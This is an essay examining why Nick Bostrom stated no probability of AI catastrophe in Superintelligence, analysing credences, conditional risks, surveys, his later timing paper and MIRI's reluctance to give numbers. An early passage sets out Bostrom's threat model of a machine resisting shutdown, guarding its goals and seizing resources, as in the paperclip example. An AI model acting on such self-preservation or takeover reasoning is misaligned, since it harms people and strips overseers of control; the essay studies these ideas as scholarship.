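# Why Bostrom gave no probability of AI catastrophe in Superintelligence (2014)

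## What would it mean to state a probability of AI catastrophe?

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* is a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about what might happen if people built a superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He argues that such a system would be very hard to control, and that existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or something comparably final) is "a plausible default outcome" of creating one. He never gives his own probability for that outcome.

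Bostrom studies risk for a living, so it is curious that *Superintelligence* gives no probability of AI catastrophe. Explaining the omission requires knowing which number is missing, because people use the phrase "the probability of AI catastrophe" for several.

### The book and its setting

When *Superintelligence* came out, Bostrom was a professor of philosophy at Oxford. He also directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre he had founded there in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects and what might cut them short. The university closed the institute in April 2024.

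Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) were similarly reluctant to give numbers. MIRI is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on making advanced AI systems safe. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It took its present name in January 2013 to end confusion with Singularity University, which had just acquired MIRI's annual conference, according to MIRI (2013).

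The book's central argument is roughly that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine need not have goals that people would recognise as good. Staying switched on, keeping its goals intact and acquiring resources would probably help it achieve whatever goals it has. Bostrom (2014), in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, gives the example of a machine whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. It might eliminate people to stop them from switching it off, and use the atoms in their bodies for more paperclips. One project might also get so far ahead of the others that its system could impose its goals on the whole world, in which case a careless choice of goal would affect everyone.

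In 2014, nobody had built the kind of machine this argument was about. Bostrom described the AI of the day as mostly specialised programs that played chess, ranked search results or transcribed speech. When he and his colleagues surveyed AI experts, the median estimate was a 50% chance that human-level machine intelligence, defined as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, would exist by mid-century. That estimate covers only whether someone builds such a machine, not what happens afterwards.

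*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) recounts that before Bostrom's book, the topic had appeared mainly in conference papers, edited volumes and a few journalistic books. Bostrom gave it a much wider audience. Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended the book, while newspaper columnists replied that existing AI was too limited to worry about. Brundage points out that this missed Bostrom's claim that the work of making the machines safe might need to start now even if they were decades away. More careful sceptics questioned particular steps in the argument. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could outrun the rest of the world, on the grounds that intelligence is many separate skills with no single place to improve it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that a wall of complexity might stop machines, and perhaps people too, from ever becoming vastly more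 intelligent.

### Credence and frequency

Some probabilities come from counting. Bostrom's example is asteroid impacts, which he contrasted with AI in a 2015 interview with Faggella, in *Existential Risks Now to Yield AI Enrichment, Not Destruction*. He had explained the asteroid case more fully in a 2012 interview excerpted in io9's *Are we underestimating the risk of human extinction?*, where he said that craters on the Earth and the Moon show how often impacts of a given size occur, and telescopes show whether anything large is on its way.

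Suppose a surface 100 million years old has 20 craters above a certain size (these figures are invented). That is an average of one impact every 5 million years, or a chance of about 1 in 50,000 per century. Impacts big enough to end the species are too rare to count this way, but smaller ones help because they show how frequency falls as size increases. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, makes this point and adds that most of the serious risks have no such precedent.

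Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no past cases from which to calculate how often one causes a catastrophe. Humans have survived alongside asteroids and volcanoes for over a hundred thousand years, which is some reason to think that neither will wipe them out in the next hundred, but that record is little help in estimating the risk from superintelligent machines, which they have never lived alongside.

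A probability of AI catastrophe therefore has to be a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Someone whose credence in a claim is 0.2 is as confident of it as of drawing a red ball at random from an urn in which 20 of every 100 balls are red. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, a 2013 paper by Bostrom, uses a more demanding definition, in which the probability of a risk is "(something like) the credence that an ideally reasonable observer should assign" to it on the evidence available now. Under that definition, a person who says "20%" is reporting their own degree of belief and also guessing what the evidence supports, and the guess can be poor.

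A credence can be reasonable even when the feared event turns out to have been impossible. Bostrom cites the first atomic bomb, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but given what was known at the time, there was a risk, and decisions had to take it into account. The usual way to pin down what a credence means is to ask what odds the person would accept in a bet, but Bostrom observes in a footnote that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since the winner could never collect.

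A frequency can also be someone's credence, as when they accept the crater figure and plan by it. But that figure rests on a count that a stranger can check, while a probability of AI catastrophe rests on how a particular person weighs a chain of arguments. It is an informal number, meaning a probability stated from judgment, without data or a tested model to compute it from.

### One set of beliefs, several numbers

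An informal number also needs a clear question, and here "AI catastrophe" leaves a good deal open.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom distinguishes four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, a technologically mature but irremediably flawed civilisation, and a good start that later goes to ruin. A worldwide tyranny that no one could ever overthrow would qualify even if billions of people lived under it. The probability of extinction alone is therefore lower than the probability of existential catastrophe, or at most equal to it.

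The paperclip machine is hard to classify. Bostrom uses "humanity" in that paper to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, which would arguably include a machine that killed every human being. Read literally, his definition might put that outcome under flawed civilisation. Most people would call it extinction, and that is the term used below.

A probability of catastrophe also depends on the period it covers. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which Bostrom notes amounts to about 9.5% over a century. The same assumption looks negligible as an annual figure but alarming as a figure for the century.

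The biggest differences come from conditions. A conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe supposing that something else happens, such as the arrival of superintelligence. An unconditional risk drops the supposition and so has to allow for the chance that superintelligence never arrives. Write *S* for the arrival of superintelligence this century and *C* for an existential catastrophe from AI this century. Then

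P(C) = P(C given S) × P(S) + P(C given not S) × P(not S).

Suppose a researcher thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving this century and, if it arrives, a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. Assume for simplicity that only a superintelligence could cause this kind of catastrophe, and that it would do so soon after arriving. Her estimate of the risk this century is then 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. She could tell one interviewer "40%" and another "20%" without changing her mind.

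A few more invented beliefs widen the spread. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that superintelligence will eventually arrive, and that the 40% applies whenever it does. She also thinks a catastrophe would have a three in four chance of being an extinction. The 40% is an average of 60% if nobody did any further safety work and 20% if people did a lot, and she thinks these two cases are equally likely whatever the date of arrival.

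| What someone asks her | Her answer | How she gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if superintelligence arrives and nobody does further safety work | 60% | her assumption |
| Risk if superintelligence arrives | 40% | average of 60% and 20% |
| Risk at any time in the future | 36% | 0.9 × 0.4 |
| Risk this century | 20% | 0.5 × 0.4 |
| Risk of extinction this century | 15% | 0.2 × 0.75 |
| Risk this century if people do the safety work | 10% | 0.5 × 0.2 |

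Any of these could appear in a headline as "the probability of AI catastrophe". So could a person's "p(doom)", the informal shorthand that people in the field later adopted for someone's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. People define p(doom) in different ways.

In the top row, Bostrom's word "default" describes what happens if nobody does enough to prevent it. Brundage reads the argument this way, as a reason to take great care over how such systems are designed and governed. Someone could fully accept the warning, expect people to heed it, and still assign quite a low unconditional probability to catastrophe. So we can't infer even a rough probability for the century from Bostrom's phrase.

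People with very different beliefs can also arrive at the same number. Suppose one person takes Bengio's wall seriously and gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving this century, with a 40% risk of catastrophe if it does. Another expects superintelligence with a probability of 80% but puts the risk at only 5%, because they are persuaded by Hanson's objection that no single system could get far enough ahead to take over. Both report a 4% risk for the century, though they disagree about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. News that superintelligence was close would alarm the first person far more than the second.

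### Four ways to express a likelihood

Suppose an author has settled which question to answer. There are still four ways to convey the answer.

One way to state a probability of AI catastrophe is as a **point estimate**, a single figure such as 20%. A point estimate is easy to compare with other people's figures and to use in a calculation, but it does not show how firmly the author holds it. A person can give the same 50% for heads on a coin they have tossed a thousand times and for a question they have never thought about.

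An author can instead give a **range**. Bostrom reports that President Kennedy is said to have put the chance of nuclear war with the Soviet Union at "somewhere between one out of three and even". A range indicates some doubt, though it is not always clear what kind. Kennedy may have meant that he was undecided, or that sensible advisers' estimates differed by about that much. Anyone who has to act on a range will usually end up treating it as a single number within it.

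A **verbal probability** is a word or phrase used in place of a number. Bostrom used one in 2014 when he told Labaree, in *Our science-fiction apocalypse*, that global warming was "very unlikely" to produce an existential catastrophe. Part of the appeal is that nobody could mistake such a phrase for a measurement, but readers have to supply the magnitude themselves. "Very unlikely" might mean 5% or one in a million, and the difference matters when the outcome is the end of the world. The wording can also change when someone else summarizes it. Bostrom wrote of a "plausible" default outcome, but Brundage summarized the default outcome as "likely" to be catastrophic. Brundage may have had other passages of the book in mind, but most people wouldn't call an outcome likely if its probability were well under one half, though it could still be plausible.

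The last option is **silence**, in which the author explains how a catastrophe could come about without saying how likely it is. The author may still use probability extensively to reason about other things. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a 2015 New Yorker profile of Bostrom, says he rarely makes concrete predictions but relies on probability theory for his insights. A silent author may also have a credence and keep it private.

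An author can mix the four, as Bostrom does in *Superintelligence*, where he describes the likelihood of catastrophe in words and doesn't state his own probability. By his own account, though, he didn't need a crater record to have one. He had written in 2002 that people must base their decisions on subjective estimates of risk, because those are the only estimates they have. So he presumably had some credence in AI catastrophe in 2014, however vague, or could have formed one if pressed. Why did he leave it out of the book, and was that sounder than printing an informal number and saying plainly how little evidence supported it?

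## Did Bostrom give figures before or after the book?

In 2002, Bostrom published his own estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from all causes combined. In 2008 he helped publish an estimate for AI alone, but it summarised other people's guesses.

### The 25% floor

Near the end of his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom wrote that in his "subjective opinion" it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He gave no time frame, so the 25% is not an estimate for this century.

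Bostrom arrived at the 25% figure after describing two ways of estimating the risk. The direct way is to list everything that could go wrong, give each item a probability, and subtract the total from one to get the chance that things turn out well. The indirect way starts from general facts about humanity's situation. For example, astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, so something must usually stop life from spreading between the stars. If that obstacle still lies ahead of humanity, the outlook is poor. Bostrom thought it could easily lie in the past, in some very unlikely step in the evolution of life, so he didn't think this argument settled much. He weighed both kinds of evidence and concluded that the risk was substantial. But he never published the list of probabilities that the direct method requires, so readers can't work out how much of the 25% came from AI.

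Bostrom did publish a ranking of what he called "bangs", sudden disasters that wipe out intelligent life from Earth. He ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, below the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology (microscopic robots that copy themselves and eat the biosphere), nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off. A genetically engineered virus came fifth.

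Taken literally, this ranking means Bostrom can have given AI, in fourth place, a probability of at most 25%. Only one cause can finally wipe everyone out, so the probabilities of the top four can't add up to more than 100%. If they added up to 40%, AI would get at most 10%. The ranking sets no lower limit, and it is weak evidence of his views because he offered the order of the bangs as a starting point for discussion. He also listed a flawed superintelligence second among the "shrieks", futures in which civilisation becomes very advanced but achieves only a sliver of what would have been worth having. He said only that shrieks seemed to have "substantial probability".

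AI was not yet his main worry. In the same paper he recommended getting superintelligence early because it could help people deal with other dangers, particularly nanotechnology. The 25% is therefore a poor measure of his view of AI in 2002, and a worse one of his view in 2014.

### Other people's guesses

In July 2008, members of the Future of Humanity Institute's circle filled in an informal survey at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. Sandberg and Bostrom reported the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008). For superintelligent AI, these were a 10% chance of at least a million deaths before 2100, a 5% chance of at least a billion, and a 5% chance of human extinction.

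The last two figures are equal, which suggests that many participants thought an AI disaster big enough to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone, though medians don't show how each person answered. By contrast, the median estimates for natural pandemics were 60% for a million deaths, 5% for a billion and 0.05% for extinction. The median for extinction from all causes was 19%.

Sandberg and Bostrom cautioned readers not to rely heavily on these results. They had excluded blank answers, but some people may have left a box blank to mean zero probability, in which case the true medians would be lower. People at a conference on global catastrophe are also presumably more worried about it than most. The report plots individual answers as unnamed grey dots, so if Bostrom filled in the form himself, readers can't tell which answer was his.

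The 5% estimate is the only figure for AI extinction in the work Bostrom published before the book, and it came from the conference participants.

In his 2013 paper on existential risk prevention, Bostrom wrote that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century, from all causes, were fairly typical among people who had looked into the question. He did not quite endorse that range, adding that such estimates depend heavily on subjective judgment and that the most reasonable figure might be substantially higher or lower. Others had given estimates of their own. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction over the next five centuries at more than 30%, and Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave civilisation no better than even odds of lasting until 2100.

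The 2013 range of 10–20% is compatible with the 2002 floor of 25%, because the range covers one century and the floor covers all of them. If the risk were 15% in every century, the chance of a disaster within two centuries would be 1 − 0.85², or about 28%, which is already above the floor. The lower figures in 2013 therefore don't necessarily mean that Bostrom had become more optimistic.

### "Less than 50%"

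The closest thing to a figure for AI from Bostrom himself is a forum commenter's recollection, about nine years after the book came out, that he had said "less than 50% risk of doom" in a lecture on it. The comment doesn't include the question he was answering, or when and where he gave the lecture. He gave more than one. Google released a recording of a talk on 22 September 2014, which was shared in the blog post *Nick Bostrom* (2014), and Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014) presents another, from 14 October. A second commenter in the same discussion thought that Bostrom's figure in 2014 had been below 20%. The commenters could both be right, but without his exact words their reports are hearsay.

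If the first commenter remembered correctly, "less than 50%" would rule out the idea that Bostrom privately thought catastrophe was nearly certain. It would show little else, because 45% and 0.1% both fit.

We also don't know which risk he meant. Like the invented researcher in the earlier table, Bostrom could truthfully have said "less than 50%" while believing that catastrophe was the more likely outcome if nobody acted. The remark therefore doesn't conflict with his calling catastrophe a "plausible default outcome".

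### What he told interviewers

In later interviews, Bostrom tended to answer in words rather than figures. In The Spectator's *How can we be certain a machine isn’t conscious?* (2022), the interviewer asked how much faith he had that democratic institutions could prevent an apocalypse, from AI or anything else. Bostrom was less pessimistic than the interviewer expected, and he talked about ways to make policy "slightly less bad". He gave no probability himself, though he suggested that governments use prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as probabilities.

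He was just as vague about dates elsewhere in that interview. He said that AI had progressed faster than expected, but when the conversation turned to his eight-year-old son, he said that people are unsure about the timescales and that it might not happen in the boy's lifetime.

More recently, in *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, he spoke to Raskin about having spent his career on how things could go wrong. He found it sad that this "still looks plausible" and called the difficulty of aligning AI systems (getting them to pursue the goals people intend) "an unfortunate vindication". Raskin didn't ask him for a probability.

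Bostrom had also used the word "plausible" in the book. Vindication should make a person more confident, so his credence may have risen, but the word is too vague to show whether it did. In another second-hand report, a forum commenter paraphrased an interview with the podcaster Liv Boeree in which Bostrom apparently said that his estimate of doom had gone up, at least when he included dangers other than AI. The commenter didn't say by how much, and advised people to listen to the recording rather than rely on the paraphrase.

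### A paper full of probabilities

Bostrom gave probabilities of AI catastrophe throughout a later paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive, if all they care about is how long and how well they live. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but people die of age and disease in the meantime. He compares the choice to a heart patient's decision about a dangerous operation.

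His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching gives people more expected years of life if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

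which holds as long as *x* is below about 97%.

The 97% is a break-even point, the highest risk at which the gamble is still worth taking on those assumptions, though it could easily be misquoted as Bostrom's own estimate of the risk. It is calculated entirely from the two life expectancies, not from Bostrom's opinion of how dangerous superintelligence is. If superintelligence raised the 40 years only to 60, the break-even point would fall to 33%.

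In the next model, people can choose when to launch, and the risk falls each year as safety research advances. He runs the model for seven starting risks between 1% and 99%. The first two columns below give his results if the risk falls by 10% of its current value each year. The last column is calculated from them.

| Risk if launched today | Best time to launch | Risk by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | at once | 1% |
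| 5% | at once | 5% |
| 20% | after 8.1 months | about 19% |
| 50% | after 9.4 years | about 19% |
| 80% | after 13.8 years | about 19% |
| 95% | after 15.5 years | about 19% |
| 99% | after 15.9 years | about 19% |

However high the risk starts, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to about 19%. Another year of research would then lower the risk by about 1.9 percentage points. But one person in 40 would die during that year, and 81% of those people would have survived the launch, so waiting would lose about 2 percentage points, slightly more than the research would gain. Like the 97%, this 19% depends on the assumptions. If research halved the risk every year, the best time to launch would be when it reached about 3%.

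A reader who thinks the risk is 20% and one who thinks it is 95% can both use this table to see how much they disagree about how long to wait. Bostrom doesn't have to say which of them he agrees with.

The paper's one apparent estimate of the risk, an average of 50%, doesn't show what he believed. When he adds safety tests to the model, he needs a starting belief about the risk for the tests to revise, so he makes seven values equally likely. He chose values that are symmetric around 50% (1% and 99%, 5% and 95%, 20% and 80%), so they would average 50% whatever his own view was. He calls this starting point "agnostic".

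He gives his own opinion only in words. He writes that launching superintelligence "entails substantial risk". He describes Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, as extremely pessimistic. He says that some of the most extreme inputs in his tables may be unrealistic. From this it seems safe to infer that he doesn't put the risk close to 99% or consider it trivial, but hardly anything more precise.

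Bostrom posted a version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong and advised readers at the top not to fixate on the specific numbers. Much of the argument in the comments was about ethics instead. One critic complained that Bostrom had settled the answer in advance by counting only the interests of people who are already alive. That is a fair objection to basing policy on the paper, since Bostrom usually holds that an existential catastrophe would be so bad mostly because future generations would be lost. He replied that it can be useful to work out what follows from different theoretical positions. He evidently also wrote another reply, saying that he wouldn't call this ethical stance the correct one or endorse it all things considered. So the 97% doesn't even represent how much risk he personally thinks the world should accept.

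Bostrom treats the probability of doom much as he treats the ethics, by working out what would follow from each possibility and leaving open which one is true. He did this to some extent as early as 2002, when he gave a minimum estimate of 25% and added that the subject would deserve serious attention even at 1%.

Bostrom became less forthcoming about total risk. In 2002 he gave a figure as his own opinion, in 2013 he reported what others typically said, and in 2026 he left the reader to choose the figure. Apart from the hearsay about the lecture, none of these papers and interviews contains his own probability for AI alone. He ranked that risk in 2002, printed other people's guesses in 2008, and calculated with hypothetical values in 2026. Still, he was willing to publish the 25% floor, a number based on judgment about something that had never happened. Unless he had turned against such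 numbers altogether by 2014, he must have had a narrower reason for leaving one out of the book.

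## Why did the book leave the number out?

Bostrom doesn't mention the omission in *Superintelligence*, so we can only guess at his motive. Perhaps he had no data, or expected unknown considerations to upset any estimate. He may have disliked giving a figure that looks more exact than the evidence allows, feared that readers would react to the number and ignore the argument, or wanted academics to take him seriously. A note at the back of the book rules out the simpler explanation that he disapproved of putting numbers on such questions at all.

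### The endnote

Bostrom ends his first chapter with surveys of expert opinion on the future of AI. He concludes that the results, though weak, suggest that a wide range of outcomes may have a significant chance of happening, including some as bad as human extinction. He defends the use of such forecasts in endnote 84, which is attached to that sentence.

Bostrom begins with the case against expert forecasts. Researchers have found them unreliable in many fields, and he sees every reason to expect the same in AI. Forecasters tend to be overconfident, assigning too little probability to their favourite hypothesis being wrong.

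Bostrom still thinks people should give probabilities for such things, because many of our actions depend on which long-term consequences we consider more plausible, and judging one consequence more plausible than another is already a probabilistic prediction. A government that funds no research on controlling AI has in effect bet that the risk is small, even if no minister ever gives a figure. Bostrom writes that refusing to state probabilities wouldn't solve the problem and "would just hide it from view". To correct for overconfidence, he recommends widening the intervals and spreading credence over more possibilities. In the longer run, he hopes training and institutions will make forecasters better calibrated, so that the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

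In support he cites his earlier paper *Technological revolutions* (Bostrom, 2007), which describes several obstacles to judging a technology, such as nanotechnology, before it has transformed society. The long-term effects are unpredictable and depend partly on what people choose to do, and a large enough change can reshape culture and perhaps human nature. He treats these as difficulties that a rational assessment has to face. His 2009 essay *The Future of Humanity* makes the related point that people can cope with some surprises by reacting quickly, but there may be traps they could avoid only through foresight. It adds that, strictly speaking, every meaningful decision requires some prediction, even if only of the form "if we do *x*, *y* will follow".

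However, one passage in the 2007 paper could support leaving a number out. It discusses the convention that scientists shouldn't argue *ad hominem*, by pointing to the person who makes a claim. Bostrom accepts that a claim's validity doesn't depend on who makes it. But no scientist can check all the primary evidence, so everyone relies on clues about whether a source is honest, competent or well funded by an interested party, and an *ad hominem* argument can supply such clues. He suggests that people restrict these arguments anyway because experience shows that discussions which allow them freely tend to turn into feuds.

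Bostrom doesn't apply this reasoning to numbers, although an author could leave out an informative figure because of what readers would do with it. In the endnote on explicit probabilities, he favours giving them.

### Calculating a risk and having a credence

In October 2015, fifteen months after the book came out, Bostrom told Faggella that there was "just no way to calculate the probability" of superintelligent machines destroying us. This is the closest he has come to explaining the omission, and it seems to contradict the endnote.

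I think the conflict is only apparent, because "calculate" has a narrow meaning. Bostrom also told Faggella that the biggest existential risks were not directly open to "rigorous quantification". He knew what that involved, because he had attempted it in a 2005 paper with the physicist Max Tegmark on whether a physics experiment or a natural event could destroy the local fabric of space. Humanity's survival so far is poor evidence about this, since nobody would be left to record the disaster if it had happened here. Bostrom and Tegmark instead used data on when planets form. If such disasters were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, because later planets would rarely last long enough to produce observers. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that the disasters are rare, but nobody has comparable data for superintelligence.

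But a credence doesn't need a calculation. Bostrom had accepted this in 2002, when he wrote that people must act on subjective estimates. He still described his work in terms of credences in the year of the Faggella interview. In *The Doomsday Invention*, the New Yorker profile, Khatchadourian (2015) quotes him on why he dislikes science fiction. Bostrom says anyone can think of something radical, but the question is whether we can find "sufficient reason for updating our credence function", meaning the whole set of probabilities a person assigns to different possibilities.

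So Bostrom could consistently believe that nobody can calculate the risk and that everyone who thinks about it should have a credence. The interview explains why the book contains no calculated probability, but not why it lacks an informal estimate.

Bostrom's doubts about expert opinion don't explain the omission either, because he published survey results despite them. He and the philosopher Vincent Müller had polled four groups, and only 170 of the 549 people they approached replied. One question was about the long-term effect of human-level machine intelligence on humanity. On average, respondents gave a 17.2% probability to "extremely bad", which the survey defined as existential catastrophe. Among the most cited AI researchers the average was 7.6%. Bostrom printed both averages in an endnote. He warns readers not to read too much into the surveys, above all because of the "inherent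 unreliability" of subjective opinions. His own opinion was presumably subjective too, but he could have printed his figure next to the averages with the same warning.

Perhaps Bostrom saw a difference between a survey and his own estimate. Even a poor survey shows what some group of experts believes, whereas his figure would have been a sample of one. Readers might also have given it far more weight than a stranger's answer, because he had made the argument. That would be a sensible reason for caution, but he doesn't state it.

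### The range he didn't give

*Superintelligence* gives no range for the probability of AI catastrophe, such as "between 5% and 60%" (my example, not Bostrom's). One would expect a range like that if Bostrom had a credence and followed his own advice about wide intervals.

The omission is partly excusable because widening an interval works best for a quantity such as a date. The experts in the survey gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2022 and a 90% chance by 2075, which put 80% of their credence on a period of 53 years. Someone who thinks they are overconfident can lengthen that period, as Bostrom does in the book when he says that a 10% chance of no such machine by 2075, or even by 2100, seems too low. In an interview that September, he again recommended spreading probability over a wide range of arrival dates, but when the interviewer asked what risk superintelligence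 would pose, he described the risk in words.

A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so a forecaster can't spread her credence over intermediate outcomes. If she worries about overconfidence, she can only move her estimate away from the extremes, say from 2% to 5%, or from 98% to 90%. She would still have a number to state, and she could also give a range to show where she thinks reasonable people might end up after reading her arguments. The excuse therefore does little to justify leaving the number out, and Bostrom seems not to have fully followed the advice in his endnote.

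The way he reports his other opinions is more helpful. In the pages on the survey he gives his own view three times, each time as a correction to what the experts thought:

- They put too little probability on late arrival dates.
- They gave superintelligence a 10% chance of following within two years of human-level machines and a 75% chance within thirty. He considers it more likely than they did that superintelligence would follow relatively soon.
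- He has a "more polarized outlook" on the consequences, and thinks an extremely good or extremely bad outcome somewhat more likely than something in between.

Bostrom doesn't give his own figure for any of these. Taken literally, the last one implies that the two extremes together are more than 50% likely. But he doesn't divide that between the good extreme and the bad one, so his credence in catastrophe could have been 5% or 50%.

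Bostrom was willing to give speculative numbers on other questions. *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*, Pacific Standard's review of the book, cites his estimate that a superintelligence could run 10⁵⁸ simulated people if it turned the whole explorable universe into a computer. Bostrom adds that the true number is probably larger. Elsewhere he estimates the number of neurons available to evolution. He multiplies 10¹⁹ insects by 10⁵ neurons each to get 10²⁴, then raises the total to 10²⁵ to allow for other animals.

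These estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but Bostrom shows how he reached the neuron figure, so a reader who thinks insects have fewer neurons can redo the calculation. The survey figures come from people he can point to. At least in the pages on expert opinion, he leaves out numbers that would have rested only on his own judgment. This suggests that he didn't make a special decision about doom. He seems to have had a habit of putting his personal credences in words, including his credence in catastrophe. He didn't always do this, as the 25% floor shows, but such a habit fits the book better than a general objection to numbers does.

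### How much the argument needed

Leaving the number out also did little to weaken Bostrom's main argument. In the preface he says he is most concerned to reject what he calls the "null hypothesis", that we can, for the time being, safely or reasonably ignore the prospect of superintelligence. To refute this he has to show that the risk isn't negligible, which he can do without settling whether it is 5% or 50%.

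Suppose a research programme would reduce the risk by a hundredth of its current level, and count only the roughly 7 billion people alive in 2014. If the risk of everyone dying is 50%, the programme saves 0.5 × 0.01 × 7 billion, or 35 million lives on average. If the risk is 1%, it saves 700,000. Either figure would justify paying a few dozen researchers, and Bostrom would also count future generations, which makes both figures much larger.

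His practical recommendations at the end of the book also don't depend on the exact risk. He says that people should prefer problems whose solution would help "across a wide range of scenarios", because even well-meant work can do harm when so much is uncertain. He recommends more analysis of the strategic situation and building a base of researchers and donors who take the future seriously. A reader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and one who puts it at 50% could both support that. If Bostrom had printed 30%, some readers would have argued about the figure, including people who already agreed that the risk was too large to ignore.

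The size of the risk does matter for other questions in the book, such as how long to wait before creating superintelligence. In another endnote, Bostrom gives a rule for people who discount future benefits as economists do. If they discount the future by *x*% a year, and the yearly risk of existential catastrophe from other sources is *y*%, the best time to go ahead is when another year of delay would reduce the risk from superintelligence by less than *x* + *y* percentage points.

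With a discount rate of 3% and a background risk of 0.5%, it is worth waiting as long as each extra year reduces the risk by at least 3.5 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 3% should go ahead at once, since even eliminating it within a year would be too small a reduction, while someone who puts it at 60% might have good reason to wait for years. Readers need at least a rough probability to apply this rule, and Bostrom leaves them to supply their own, as he does again in his 2026 paper on timing. The claim that he didn't need a number is therefore convincing for his case that people should do research, but much less convincing for the question of when to build the machine.

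### Which explanations have evidence behind them

Bostrom's worries about prediction may not be his reason for giving no probability, so the table labels each possible reason by the evidence for it. "Documented" means that he has said it himself about the probability of AI catastrophe. "Inferred" means that it fits what he wrote about something else, or how he structured the book. "Unsupported" means that little or nothing connects it with the omission.

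| Proposed reason | Relevant evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No data from which to calculate | He told Faggella this in 2015 | Documented, but after the book |
| The argument didn't need a number | He was arguing against ignoring the risk | Inferred |
| Unknown considerations | He expected to have missed some important ones | Inferred |
| Spurious precision | He hedged in words and recommended wide intervals | Inferred, weakly |
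| Framing | He worried about misreading, but printed other people's figures | Unsupported |
| Credibility with academics | He quoted a complaint about "respectability" in AI research | Unsupported |

Bostrom warns in the preface that he has probably missed considerations that would invalidate some or all of his conclusions. But he evidently didn't think that such unknowns justified refusing to give probabilities. The 2007 paper that he cites against refusing is also his reference for "crucial considerations", ideas that could overturn a whole view of what is desirable. It is only an inference that unknown considerations stopped him from giving a number, and his endnote suggests responding to them by being less confident in whatever number one has.

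The explanation that Bostrom wanted to avoid spurious precision has a similar weakness. He says he chose each "might" and "probably" in the book with care, which shows that he wanted to convey how unsure he was. A range such as "somewhere between 5% and 60%" would also have conveyed this, and few readers would mistake it for a measurement.

The evidence that Bostrom left the number out because of framing is weak. In the preface he complains about readers who mistake a new idea for the nearest familiar cliché, but that complaint is about ideas, not figures. He was probably not very afraid of alarming numbers, since he printed an average of 17.2% for existential catastrophe, though only in an endnote. He told readers of his 2026 paper not to fixate on the numbers, but that is poor evidence of what he was thinking twelve years earlier.

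*Superintelligence* gives little support to the theory that Bostrom left the number out to protect his credibility, though the subject did have a reputation to overcome. Khatchadourian describes Bostrom's achievement as bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas from the margins of academic life, and reports that the computer scientist Jaron Lanier still thought the debate was really about religion. In the book, Bostrom quotes the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who complained that worries about "respectability" had made AI researchers timid. But Nilsson meant that they no longer dared to aim for human-level intelligence, and he wasn't discussing probabilities of disaster. The book also doesn't read like the work of someone who put respectability first, since Bostrom dedicates it to a one-eyed sparrow from a fable about raising an owl.

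Nothing Bostrom has said since the book came out suggests that he had a frightening number and kept it back. In the book, he was willing to say when he would withhold something. In the second chapter he tells readers not to expect a blueprint for a generally intelligent machine, and adds that if he had one he "most certainly would not have published it". He gives no such notice about the probability of catastrophe.

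The only documented reason, a lack of data, isn't enough by itself, since it hadn't stopped Bostrom from publishing the 25% floor in 2002. The most likely explanation is that he had no way to calculate the probability and, though this part is inferred, his case for research didn't depend on it, so he stated his own credence in words, as he did his other opinions about the survey. If that is right, he may never have decided against giving a number.

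## Why did researchers at MIRI also avoid numbers?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, decided against giving numbers. He explained why in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, a 2008 essay for the blog Overcoming Bias that is reprinted on Read the Sequences. He expected the essay to surprise some readers because they knew him as an advocate of probability theory.

### "Numbers should come from numbers"

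Yudkowsky thinks that the laws of probability govern all reasoning under uncertainty, much as physics governs everything that moves, but that people often can't do the calculations. To revise a belief exactly, a person would have to work out how likely the new evidence is under every possible hypothesis. He pointed out in a later comment that the full set of hypotheses would probably be too large for a computer to hold, let alone a person.

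His example is catching a ball. A fielder would do better to let his brain's built-in mechanisms handle it. In principle, he could instead assign a probability to every landing spot, revise them all with each glance, and work out the expected result of every possible movement.

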